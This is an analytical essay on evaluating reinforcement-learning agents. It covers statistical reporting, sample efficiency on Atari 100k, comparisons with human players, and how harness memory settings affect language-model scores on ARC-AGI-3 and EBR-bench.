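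Statistics also can't correct for a baseline whose score differs from paper to paper. DreamerV3 scores 17.1 at Pong in the table by Peng and colleagues, which uses a re-implementation, and −4 in the one by Liu and colleagues, which uses the original paper's result. On the human scale, these scores are 1.07 and 0.47. Lu and colleagues got −5.5 when they reproduced DreamerV3 themselves. A new agent scoring 10 would beat DreamerV3 or lose to it depending on which table its developers used.

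Tanaka and Mahmood complain instead that readers mistake these intervals for the spread between runs. An interval for an average narrows with more runs, but the spread doesn't. They trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed, and even a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. They propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the task's score range. The spread matters most to someone who can train only once, who may be better off with a method that has a slightly lower average but no failed runs.

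### Why results don't add up

Better statistics can establish which method did better on a benchmark. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that readers of a paper want to know whether the method will also work on some other problem, which the paper usually doesn't name. Hardly anyone cares about Atari scores for their own sake. Every paper about an algorithm is therefore implicitly a claim that the training method will generalise to new problems. This differs from the generalisation gap in Procgen, which concerns whether a trained policy will work on new levels.

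Computer vision could check such claims on ImageNet, its standard collection of labelled photographs, which was useful in itself and similar enough to other vision tasks to stand in for them. Reinforcement learning has no agreed target problem of this kind, so readers can't use a table of benchmark results to judge how well a method would work on their own problem. They ignore the results and take only the idea from the paper.

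Vinitsky uses this to explain why PPO, an algorithm from about 2016, is still heavily used. PPO has already worked in games, robotics and language models, and that record is better evidence of how it will do on the next problem than a new method's benchmark table is for the new method. A new technique becomes widely used mainly when it comes with a spectacular success, as tree search did with Go, but it could still perform worse than existing methods on other problems.

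Parts of this are well supported. *Towards Deployable RL* (2023) argued that the leading methods for Atari had become very different from those for simulated robots, which is evidence against the idea that success on either benchmark carries over. PPO has also lasted. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) still lists it among the methods for training language models, and GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's model, is a variant of it.

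The inference from PPO's survival to a failure of evaluation is weaker. PPO is simple, engineers know its quirks, and it runs well on thousands of simulators at once, so it might have survived under perfect evaluation too. Vinitsky asserts that better algorithms exist but doesn't name a general replacement. Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison of four algorithms, including PPO, on the DeepMind Control Suite suggests one candidate, TD-MPC, which learned from the least data and varied least between runs. But the suite consists of simulated control tasks, so readers with a different problem still face the difficulty Vinitsky describes.

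### Would much broader benchmarking help?

Vinitsky doubts that the field will agree on a target problem and proposes testing on a very large number of environments instead. Researchers would adopt a change only if it beat the previous best under a fixed ranking rule. Vinitsky points to PufferLib, a library of environments rewritten in fast C code, as a way to make this much testing practical, but concedes three objections to the proposal.

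One difficulty is the amount of computation needed, since even 50 runs can be too few for a firm conclusion. By Agarwal and colleagues' figures, 50 runs on the full Atari set would take over 10,000 GPU-days for a single method. Faster environments shorten only the time spent running the games. In Atari 100k, where the agent plays for just two hours, nearly all the computation goes into updating the network, so a faster game would save very little.

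Environments that need very little computation per step also favour PPO and its relatives. PPO uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it, so it needs many steps. DQN and its descendants store experience and learn from it repeatedly, which takes fewer steps but more computation per step. This is a problem for the proposal, because a benchmark meant to reveal PPO's successor would be biased towards PPO. Vinitsky accepts that PufferLib suits methods of PPO's type and leaves the others as an open problem. Reporting results under two budgets, one for steps and one for total computation, would at least make the bias visible.

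The deepest objection is that even a thousand environments are still stand-ins for the problem people care about. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a trial of very broad testing. It covers offline learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't collect more. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, including robotics, navigation and Atari, using nearly a million GPU-hours.

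Their results support Vinitsky's diagnosis more than the remedy. Different selections of datasets, each as large as the field's established benchmarks, gave conflicting rankings, so a paper that tests on one selection is weak evidence about the others. Tuning also changed the order. On 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ once both algorithms had well-chosen settings, so a ranking rule must also fix how much tuning each method gets. But testing on all the datasets produced no overall winner. The strongest algorithms were often close on average, and different ones led in different environments. The study doesn't include PPO, which has to collect its own experience, so a clearer ranking could still emerge among methods of that kind.

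Omi and colleagues used their results to build a tool that recommends an algorithm based on a dataset's characteristics. This may be a more realistic goal than a single ranking of algorithms. Researchers can test such recommendations the way they test a policy's generalisation, by deriving them from some families of environments and checking whether they predict the best algorithm on families left out. Accurate predictions would partly answer the objection about stand-ins, at least for target problems that resemble the families tested.

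Physical robots are harder to include because better code can't speed them up. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck" there too, because it takes so long to get a clear signal once the models are doing fairly well. If one policy succeeds 95% of the time and another 97%, telling them apart reliably takes well over a thousand attempts with each.

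## Measuring how much experience an agent needs

A physical robot has to collect its training samples and run its tests in real time. In a simulator, samples are almost free. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) cites a system that generated a billion frames of a 3D environment for $25. Sample efficiency therefore matters most where each sample takes time, costs money or risks breaking something.

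### Two measures on one pair of curves

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the number of samples it has used. Researchers can compare two curves by fixing a score and counting the samples each agent needed to reach it, or by fixing the number of samples and comparing scores. Dorner uses the first method and defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples needed to reach a given score on a given task.

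*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two measures differ. It compares a new agent, OG-SPR, with an older one, MR.Q, both trained to make a simulated humanoid stand up using only camera images. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Agent | Score after 500,000 samples | Score after 2 million samples |
|---|---|---|
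| MR.Q | 8 | 79 |
| OG-SPR | 12 | 339 |

With 500,000 samples, OG-SPR scores 1.5 times as much as MR.Q, although both agents are failing. With 2 million, it scores 4.3 times as much. The agents can also be compared by how many samples they need to reach the same score. MR.Q scored 79 after 2 million samples. A straight line between OG-SPR's two results reaches 79 at about 800,000 samples, which would make OG-SPR 2.5 times as sample-efficient at that score. This estimate is rough, since the real curve may not be straight and MR.Q's score of 79 has a confidence interval from 8 to 200.

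The figure of 2.5 is easier to interpret than either ratio of scores. On a real robot, it would mean finishing in 40% of the time. Dorner notes that a point may be harder to gain at one level than at another, and that doubling the score may not mean performing twice as well. But needing twice as many samples for the same result means half the efficiency on any benchmark.

Fixing the score has drawbacks too, because the result depends on the score chosen and the slower agent may never reach it. MR.Q was still far below 339 after 2 million samples, so we know only that it would need more than 2 million to reach that score. Most benchmarks fix the number of samples instead, partly because researchers then know in advance how long each run will be.

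### Atari 100k

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced with their agent SimPLe. A separate agent learns each of 26 games from scratch and may make 100,000 decisions per game. The game repeats each action for four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames of play. At 60 frames a second, that is 111 minutes, or roughly the two hours of practice that DeepMind's professional tester had before setting the human reference scores. Neither the final evaluation nor the runs researchers use to tune their settings count towards the limit.

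The Atari 100k limit of 100,000 decisions, about two hours of play, is very little for a standard algorithm. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO had 25 times as many decisions per game (2.5 million) and scored only 320 in Alien, where random play scores about 228.

SimPLe learned to predict the game's next frames and trained its policy on the predictions. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that SimPLe outscored the human in one of the 26 games. A simpler agent, DER, soon did better. It was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with only its settings changed so that it learned more from each sample.

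EfficientZero reached human level in 2021, as measured by the IQM. It learns a model of the game and searches through possible futures before each move. In 2023, BBF reached the same level without such planning (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, *Bigger, Better, Faster*). It needed a fifth as many samples to reach human level as its predecessor, SR-SPR, and at most a sixteenth as many as DQN or Rainbow.

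| Agent | Date | IQM | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 2019 | 0.183 | 2 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | at least 1 | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 1.045 | 12 |
| EASimulus | January 2026 | 1.004 | 12 |
| Ensemble with weight monitoring | August 2026 | 1.070 | 14 |
| BBF, retrained with fewer updates | November 2026 | 0.84 | 9 |
| MeanQ-BBF | November 2026 | 0.96 | 10 |

EASimulus is the world-model agent by Peng and colleagues. The August agent comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. The agent's lead of 0.025 over BBF is too small to establish much, and its mean score is lower, at 1.80 against BBF's 2.25. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) report the November figures in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. They had limited computing power and gave every agent a quarter of BBF's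 usual number of updates, so MeanQ-BBF should be compared with the retrained BBF, not the 2023 result.

The table suggests that progress on this benchmark has slowed since 2023, but it leaves out one strong agent. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* lists EfficientZero V2, which also searches ahead, as the record holder as of July 2025. Peng and colleagues excluded agents of this type from their comparison, so their record applies only to agents that don't search.

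### The games that agents still lose

Despite its IQM of 0.96, MeanQ-BBF scores below the human reference in 16 of the 26 games. In Bank Heist it is only nine points short, and its five runs vary by hundreds of points, so another set of runs could easily lower the count to 15. Most of the other gaps are much larger.

| Game | Random | Human | MeanQ-BBF | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
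| Private Eye | 27 | 69,571 | 60 | 0.00 |
| Seaquest | 61 | 42,055 | 1,524 | 0.03 |
| Alien | 185 | 7,128 | 1,205 | 0.15 |
| Hero | 225 | 30,826 | 4,950 | 0.15 |
| Amidar | 12 | 1,720 | 292 | 0.16 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 235 | 6,952 | 1,919 | 0.25 |

Other kinds of agent fail at the same games. None of the seven world-model agents that Peng and colleagues compare scores above 115 in Private Eye or 1,700 in Seaquest. The IQM excludes such failures, but the optimality gap includes them. EASimulus has an optimality gap of 0.39 even though its IQM is just above 1.

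Results in a single game can also vary widely between runs. In Kangaroo, MeanQ-BBF averaged 2,497 points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3,205. The agent must have learned the game well in some of those runs and almost nothing in others.

### How agents get more from each sample

The simplest method is to use each sample many times, as DQN and its descendants do by training on random batches from a replay buffer of stored experience. The replay ratio is the number of updates per decision. DQN's ratio is 0.25 and each batch has 32 samples, so it uses each sample about eight times on average. BBF's ratio is 8 with the same batch size, so it uses each sample about 256 times. EfficientZero's ratio is only 1.2, but its batches are eight times as large as BBF's, so it reuses samples about as much.

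Reusing experience heavily makes the network fit early experience so closely that it learns less from later experience. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, a few weights in each layer grew far larger than the rest, and the imbalance was worse at higher replay ratios. The paper's agent resets a layer when the imbalance passes a threshold.

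BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates, or about once for every five and a half minutes of play. Each reset returns the last layers to random values and moves the image-processing layers halfway towards random ones. The replay buffer keeps all the experience collected so far, so the network can relearn quickly. Just after a reset, BBF uses a discount factor of 0.97, which makes rewards beyond the next few seconds count for little. Over the next 10,000 updates it raises the factor to 0.997, which extends this horizon about tenfold. The network therefore learns a rough, short-sighted policy quickly and then refines it.

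Resets and related measures also make larger networks useful. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of SR-SPR, which uses gentler resets, its performance collapsed. BBF kept improving until its layers were four times the standard width, and did about equally well at eight times. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened the layers to twenty times the standard width, the IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. The average score in Boxing fell from 83 points to 9.

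MeanQ-BBF uses a similar number of weights but divides them among five separate networks and averages their estimates. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so one estimate that is too high by chance can lead it to a bad move. Averaging makes such errors smaller. MeanQ-BBF beat the retrained BBF in 15 of the 26 games.

Prediction tasks help when rewards are rare, because every stretch of play provides a training signal, even if the agent scores nothing. In self-prediction, the network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called a representation, and learns to predict the representations of future screens from the current one and the actions taken. Removing this task made BBF substantially worse, and EfficientZero uses almost the same one. Predicting other quantities can also help. NASDAQ, the agent by Liu and colleagues, predicts the next screen itself and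 the reward over the next few steps. Without these two tasks, its IQM on Atari 100k dropped from 0.42 to 0.23.

World-model agents such as EASimulus use the 100,000 real samples to train a simulator of the game, then train the policy entirely on simulated play. Simulated play doesn't count towards the limit, so the policy can practise for as long as its developers are willing to pay for computing, but errors in the simulator also affect what it learns.

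### What the savings cost

All these methods add computation per sample. The total for one training run is roughly

N × (e + u·g + p),

where N is the number of samples, e the computation for one step of the environment, u the number of updates per sample, g the computation for one update and p any planning before each decision. Efficient methods reduce N but increase u, g or p, so the total can go either way.

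BBF roughly matches DQN's final performance with a five-hundredth of the data. It makes 32 times as many updates per sample as DQN but fewer in total (800,000 against 12.5 million), though each update involves a much larger network. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF for ten hours per game on half of an A100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU), which is about 5 GPU-hours. EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 processor cores, which is about 34 GPU-hours without counting the processor cores.

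World models can need far more compute. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, IRIS, an agent that learns inside a world model, needs half of an A100 for a week per run, about 17 times as long as BBF. At that rate, the usual five runs on each of 26 games would take one A100 more than a year, for a total of about 240 hours of play. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports an IQM of 0.50 for IRIS, less than half of BBF's.

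MeanQ-BBF takes about eight times as much computation as BBF with the same number of samples. Each of its five networks uses all five to compute its learning targets, so one step needs 25 evaluations, compared with one for BBF. Enlarging BBF to a similar size took 14 times as much computation as the original and gave a worse result. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 only quadruples the updates, and separate papers report IQMs of 0.84 and 1.045 at those two settings. More replay may therefore improve BBF with less computation than an ensemble, though confirming this would take a test in one laboratory with equal computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect that more replay would help their ensemble too.

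When samples are easy to collect, collecting more of them is often the better choice. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF for a million decisions at the lower replay ratio, which took 2.5 times as much compute as the standard run of 100,000. It matched the score that Rainbow reaches after 20 million decisions. SR-SPR's lead over SPR, the older agent it was built on, had also faded by a million decisions, so a ranking on Atari 100k may not hold when more data is available.

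### Comparing agents with people

The two-hour limit gives the agent about as much practice as the human tester had, but the tester already knew how objects behave, while the agent starts from random weights.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a small platform game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess, and gave players no instructions. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 actions. Forty others, playing with new textures that hid what everything was, needed two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learning agent that sought out novelty took about 4 million actions with either set of textures. Changing the textures reduced the human advantage in number of actions from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600.

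The researchers could remove one kind of knowledge at a time in a larger game, which was too hard for the learning agents of the time. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Dangerous objects look attractive, and useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
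| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing that a distinct shape is worth investigating mattered more than recognising a key or a spike. In the hardest version, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The average of 20 minutes is probably too low, because the people who quit may well have been the slower ones.

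These results show that prior knowledge accounts for much of the human lead, but not how fast people would learn without it. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left. The remaining factor of 600 in the small game therefore still partly reflects prior knowledge, as well as any difference in learning ability. It was also measured on only one game, with an agent that predates most of the methods described above.

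Agents also benefit from some prior experience, because researchers have spent years choosing network sizes, reset schedules and discount factors that work on Atari. The 100,000 decisions don't include any of that practice. Whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. An employer choosing between a person and a program can reasonably let both use any prior experience. Researchers claiming that people have a better learning algorithm would need to separate what people learn during the game from what they knew before it.

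### Does efficiency on Atari carry over?

Schwarzer and colleagues checked whether BBF's design suited only the 26 games they had used to develop it. They tested it on 29 other Atari games and added a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. The new games were harder, but BBF still roughly matched DQN while using a five-hundredth of the data. Most of its design choices helped even more on these games than on the original 26.

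Efficiency carries over less well to other kinds of task. Liu and colleagues ran NASDAQ and competing agents on Atari 100k and on three sets of simulated robot-control tasks. The table gives the IQM for three of the agents. Scores on the DeepMind Control Suite are out of 1,000, and a score of 1 on Gym matches TD3, an established algorithm.

| Agent | Atari 100k | Control Suite, from images | Control Suite, from body measurements | Gym |
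|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.54 | 452 | 577 | 0.68 |
| NASDAQ | 0.42 | 701 | 898 | 1.50 |
| MR.Q | 0.41 | 686 | 886 | 1.36 |

DreamerV3 is the best of the three on Atari and the worst on everything else. Its Atari result depends on a network about 40 times the size of NASDAQ's, so size may explain part of its lead. DreamerV3 loses on control tasks whether it receives images or body measurements, so images can't explain the reversal. One remaining difference is the type of action, since an Atari agent picks one of at most 18 joystick moves, while a control agent sets a continuous force for each joint.

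OG-SPR shows the same pattern. On 28 control tasks, its mean score relative to a standard baseline was 5.05, against 2.84 for MR.Q. On Atari 100k, its interquartile mean was 0.42, against 0.40 for MR.Q, but its mean was lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent designed for continuous actions may need substantial changes to do well with discrete ones.

The history of EfficientZero supports this explanation. The original agent couldn't handle tasks with many continuous actions, so its success on Atari didn't help people training robots. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports that a redesigned version outperformed DreamerV3 by a large margin across several domains, including continuous control, using 50,000 to 200,000 samples.

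A single technique may generalise across benchmarks better than a whole agent. Peng and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to predict which parts of its observations were about to change. Its interquartile mean (IQM) on Atari 100k rose from 0.52 to 0.59, and its mean score on ten difficult control tasks rose from 606 to 724. But their two headline results come from different agents. EASimulus, which is built on a different world model, set their Atari record, and the modified DreamerV3 produced their control results.

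## Testing how fast an agent learns an unfamiliar environment

In Atari 100k the agent starts from scratch. Another kind of test lets both the agent and the human players use what they already know. A pretrained agent enters an environment without being told its rules and learns as it goes. The tester compares the number of actions it takes with the number people needed when they first encountered the same environment.

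The agent's weights usually stay fixed during the test. The agent keeps what it learns in its context window, or in notes and files it writes, and starts the next trial without any of it. Zero-shot tests also let an agent adapt within an episode, but they don't usually measure how quickly it adapts.

### AdA

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team described AdA, an agent built for this kind of test. AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world of simple objects. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects touch. For example, a black cube and a yellow ball might vanish and leave a purple pyramid. Some of the rules are hidden, so an agent that needs the pyramid has to experiment. Varying the layout, the rules and the goal gives around 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

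AdA learned by reinforcement learning over billions of steps in this world, with a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of its ability. It had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, so training rewarded policies that used early attempts to discover the rules and later ones to exploit them. With its weights frozen, AdA improved over a few attempts at new, hand-designed tasks about as quickly as human players did.

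This was strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a fast learner, at least within XLand. The new tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks, and AdA had practised learning such rules far more than any of its human opponents.

### What a player sees in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests general-purpose language models in a similar way. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, launched it in March 2026 with 135 small turn-based games. The model receives each frame as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in text form, along with the current level number. It also receives a list of the available actions, but no explanation of what they do or how to finish the level.

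In an invented example, one action moves a small square, and touching a cross rotates a pattern in the corner of the screen. The level ends when the square reaches a door while the pattern is the right way up. A player has to find out which shape it controls, notice what the cross does, guess that the door is the goal and plan a route. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls these four abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

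For comparison, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). It paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. No one played the same game twice, because a second run would partly measure memory of the first.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 people who tried the easiest game finished it, compared with 2 of the 14 who tried the hardest.

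### How the score works

ARC Prize calls its metric Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

(human baseline actions / agent's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. The baseline is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed that level (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even). Suppose five people finished a level, in 14, 18, 24, 31 and 60 actions. The baseline is 24. An agent that takes 30 actions scores (24/30)² = 0.64, and one that takes 48 scores 0.25. An agent that takes 20 actions would score 1.44, which the cap reduces to 1.15. An agent that never finishes the level scores 0.

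A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. An agent that finishes only the first four of five levels can therefore score at most 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games. Scoring counts only actions that affect the game, so a model may reason for as long as its operator is willing to pay.

Squaring makes the total hard to interpret. A model that finished every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. A score of 63% could come from a model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that scored 100% on 63% of the games and zero on the rest. The total also isn't a percentage of human ability, because the baseline leaves out people who didn't finish the level, so most people fall well short of 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*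 (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Until April 2026, the second-best human player set the baseline and no level could score above 1. ARC Prize relaxed both rules because one lucky human run could set the baseline for a level, and one slow level could spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. Under the new rules, a model can score 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level, because doing better than the baseline on one level can make up for doing worse on another.

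### From 0.5% to 100%

ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of games. It doesn't publish these games, but it has to send them to the model's provider during the test. The table gives scores on this set with the standard harness and with one that uses the provider's own memory features.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
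| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The launch score comes from Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*, and the Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the November and December figures from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

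GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This figure is presumably from the second harness, because a model that beat the median human on so many levels could hardly have scored only 62.7%. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the board and planning moves.

### Why the harness matters so much

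The two Astra scores come from the same model playing the same games. The difference is in what the software lets it remember.

OpenAI had found the problem in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Its models write private reasoning before each action. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, and the model lost its early observations.

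OpenAI changed the settings to keep Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the conversation grew too long, to summarise older material (compaction) instead of deleting it. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI justifies the settings by saying that it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

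ARC Prize had chosen a generic harness without special features because it believed a simple set-up would make a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, responding to OpenAI, ruled out software made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. Chollet granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

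ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately because they measure different things. The standard score measures how well a model learns when it has to carry its knowledge forward in notes it chooses to keep. The other score measures how well the model learns together with its provider's memory system, which is closer to what a customer would use. The 99.9% is more relevant to deciding whether to deploy Astra, while the 62.7% is more useful for studying whether a model can judge for itself what is worth remembering.

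Each condition favours some models over others. The standard harness disadvantages models trained to rely on reasoning that the harness discards. With provider features, a good score may be due as much to an engineer's summarising software as to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points under the standard harness but by only 2.5 with provider features. The second gap is small partly because both models score close to the maximum. ARC Prize also runs each test only once, so the 2.5-point gap is weak evidence of which model learns faster.

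The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness too. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. When its reasoning was preserved, it scored between 98% and 100% at every setting from medium to maximum. More effort cut the cost of the standard runs from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished games in fewer actions. Extra thinking plausibly helps under the standard harness because it partly makes up for the reasoning that isn't preserved.

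OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol and the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 are not directly comparable, because they come from different games and different harnesses. The Decoder's headline nevertheless reported the claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5. There is no simple way to correct for the different games, because ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones, yet Sol scored higher on the public games under the official harness.

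### Systems built for the games

A harness can also supply a method of reasoning. In July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several custom systems with scores of 99% to 100% on the public games, while the best verified score was 30.2%. One of these custom systems had a language model write a Python program that simulated the game, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Another accepted a guess about the rules only if it explained the whole recorded history of play.

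ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these entries, and their developers could study the public games while building them. The entries still show that language models could do much of the task months before Astra when a person supplied the method. Astra's shorthand rules served a similar purpose, but under ARC Prize's harnesses it had to come up with them itself.

The 2026 competition had stricter rules, which barred internet access and limited hardware. The research company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran for nine hours, using an open model compressed to fit on one graphics processor. Each agent tried short batches of actions, then recorded useful scripts, confirmed rules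 and rejected guesses in files it could reread.

After six hours, one version of Frieder's entry switched to weights from additional reinforcement learning, but no version trained on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices, so the result can't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. The score in the seventies also doesn't show that the system learns better than GPT-6 Astra under the standard harness, because the games and the harness both differ.

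### EBR-bench: does practice help?

The research organisation Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to measure whether a model gets better at a difficult game by playing it repeatedly. The game is Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game, played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models receive the rulebook, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, but they must discover the objectives themselves and learn to play well.

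Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Models played the game 10 or 30 times, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives.

The models repeatedly made the basic mistake of taking too much damage. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, which allows 15 rounds a day. Random play lost 3.5, which allows about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds a day to pursue objectives. They also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck, although they could use most of their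 playthroughs to experiment.

Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's strategic advice, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Later models did learn from practice. To measure this, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares two kinds of run. In one, the model has eight practice playthroughs and then two that count. In the other, it has only the two that count. Epoch takes the better of the two scored playthroughs in each case and subtracts:

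learning score = best score after practice − best score without practice.

A model that completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3. A high final score alone may only mean that the model started well. Epoch found that earlier improvements between generations of models came from higher starting scores, not from learning. In July, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three.

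GPT-6 Astra caused a different difficulty by exploiting one overpowered card. It completed all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts this way, according to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (Ou and Yen, 2026). The best human player had used the same card. Epoch called this a legitimate approach but banned the card because it let players bypass the travel and fatigue management that the test was meant to cover. The ban makes the benchmark a better measure of broad improvement at the game, but scores no longer reflect a discovery that earlier models had missed. Leading models now average above the median human and occasionally match the best human.

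That human reference also differs from ARC Prize's. Epoch recruited 15 people, some of whom already knew the game, through personal and professional networks, and 13 stayed in the study. They could spend up to 60 hours on the game, so their scores reflect practice and not just a first encounter.

The harness also had large effects here. Epoch compared two limits on how much text a model could accumulate before compaction. The lower limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and reduced Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, so using the same limit for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, wanted Epoch to make agents reorganise their notes regularly because the notes often contained contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability being tested.

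### Why the two tests seemed to disagree

Astra's 99.9% seems to contradict the headline of Epoch's July report, which suggests that AI systems can't learn new games. Most of this contradiction comes from comparing different models. GPT-5.5, which didn't improve at Earthborne Rangers, scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra did far better on both tests.

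The tests also require different kinds of learning. In ARC-AGI-3, a player discovers hidden rules and soon gets confirmation when the level number goes up. In Earthborne Rangers, the rules are available from the start, but a bad choice of deck may lower the score hours later, when its effect is hard to separate from luck in drawing cards. The model has to work out which of hundreds of decisions mattered, then record the lesson clearly enough to survive several rounds of compaction. A model that is good at discovering rules could still be poor at this.

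ARC-AGI-3 also has no equivalent of Epoch's run without practice, so its score combines the ability the model already had with what it learned during the game. Comparing scores from the two harnesses is a rough substitute. Taking away some of Astra's memory lowered its score by 37 points, but the standard harness still lets the model keep notes. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark, extends this kind of measurement to practical work. It has 134 tasks that each run for at least 12 hours, with feedback designed to let an agent improve during the run.

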